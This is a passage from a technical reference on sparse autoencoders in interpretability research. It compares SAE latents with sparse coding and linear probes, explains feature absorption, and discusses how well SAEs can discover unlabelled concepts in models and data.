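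The researchers tested how much of the error came from the encoder by keeping the trained SAE dictionaries and recalculating only the latents' values by optimisation. For TopK, the correlation with the true values rose from 0.86 to 0.95 with 3,072 features but stayed at 0.02 with 12,288. Better values can't correct a dictionary's wrong directions, so the optimisation has to be part of training.

On real activations from two vision models and two language models, sparse coding gave more repeatable results than the average of the six SAE designs. Agreement between runs was 17.6% higher for the dictionary and 35.9% higher for the latents' values. A comparison with the best of the six would be more informative.

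The artificial features occurred independently, so none was a special case of another and the test could not reveal absorption. The parent and child example suggests that absorption would still occur with sparse coding. Given the directions $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, the search in step 1 represents "short" with the merged latent alone, because that has the lowest L1 penalty. The penalty in step 3 doesn't help, since the parent and the merged latent are never active together. Solving an optimisation problem for every activation also takes much more computation than one pass through an encoder.

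### Do simple probes still win?

In 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built on SAE latents with ordinary linear probes, which apply logistic regression directly to the activations. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE probes did worse when data was scarce, when some labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data, all conditions in which a ready-made list of concepts might have helped. Google DeepMind's experiment with harmful requests, described in the previous section, had a similar outcome.

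Tests on artificial data gave the same result. On *SynthSAEBench*, logistic regression detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE, a Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. The comparison is slightly uneven because the SAE's score covers whichever features its latents resemble. But every feature in this data is a direction by design, so the gap can't be due to the model representing concepts in some other way.

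The result is almost inevitable for a single latent, because a JumpReLU latent is a linear classifier. It fires when $e \cdot x + b$ exceeds a threshold, where $e$ is its encoder direction and $b$ its bias. Logistic regression uses labels to search all such classifiers, so given enough examples, a latent can at best equal it. A better dictionary can narrow the gap by placing latents closer to the concepts people ask about. Several latents together could do better than a linear probe, though they didn't in Google DeepMind's experiment.

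None of the variants in this reference has matched a probe trained on the full activation. Matryoshka SAEs came closest on the artificial data. The experiments described earlier for the expert, gradient-trained and multilayer designs mostly compare one kind of latent with another, not with such a probe.

### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

The best defence of SAEs is still that they can find concepts without labels. Choi and colleagues point to work that uses SAEs to look for hidden biases in models and datasets, and for possible explanatory factors in scientific and medical data. Google DeepMind also used SAEs to find formatting differences in its own data.

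Most of the tests in this section don't measure discovery, because sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL all start from a concept the tester already knows. Neither poor results on these tests nor a few successful examples of discovery show whether SAEs are good at it. A direct test would be to plant an unusual property in a model or dataset, without telling the researchers what it is, and compare how often they find it with an SAE and with a simpler method that also needs no labels, such as clustering.

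Until then, a clear description is weak evidence that a latent represents something the model has learned, as the results for the random GPT-2 suggest. A latent that reappears in several training runs is a better candidate. Once researchers have used a latent to identify a concept, they can label some examples of it and train a probe, which would also find cases that the latent misses because of absorption.
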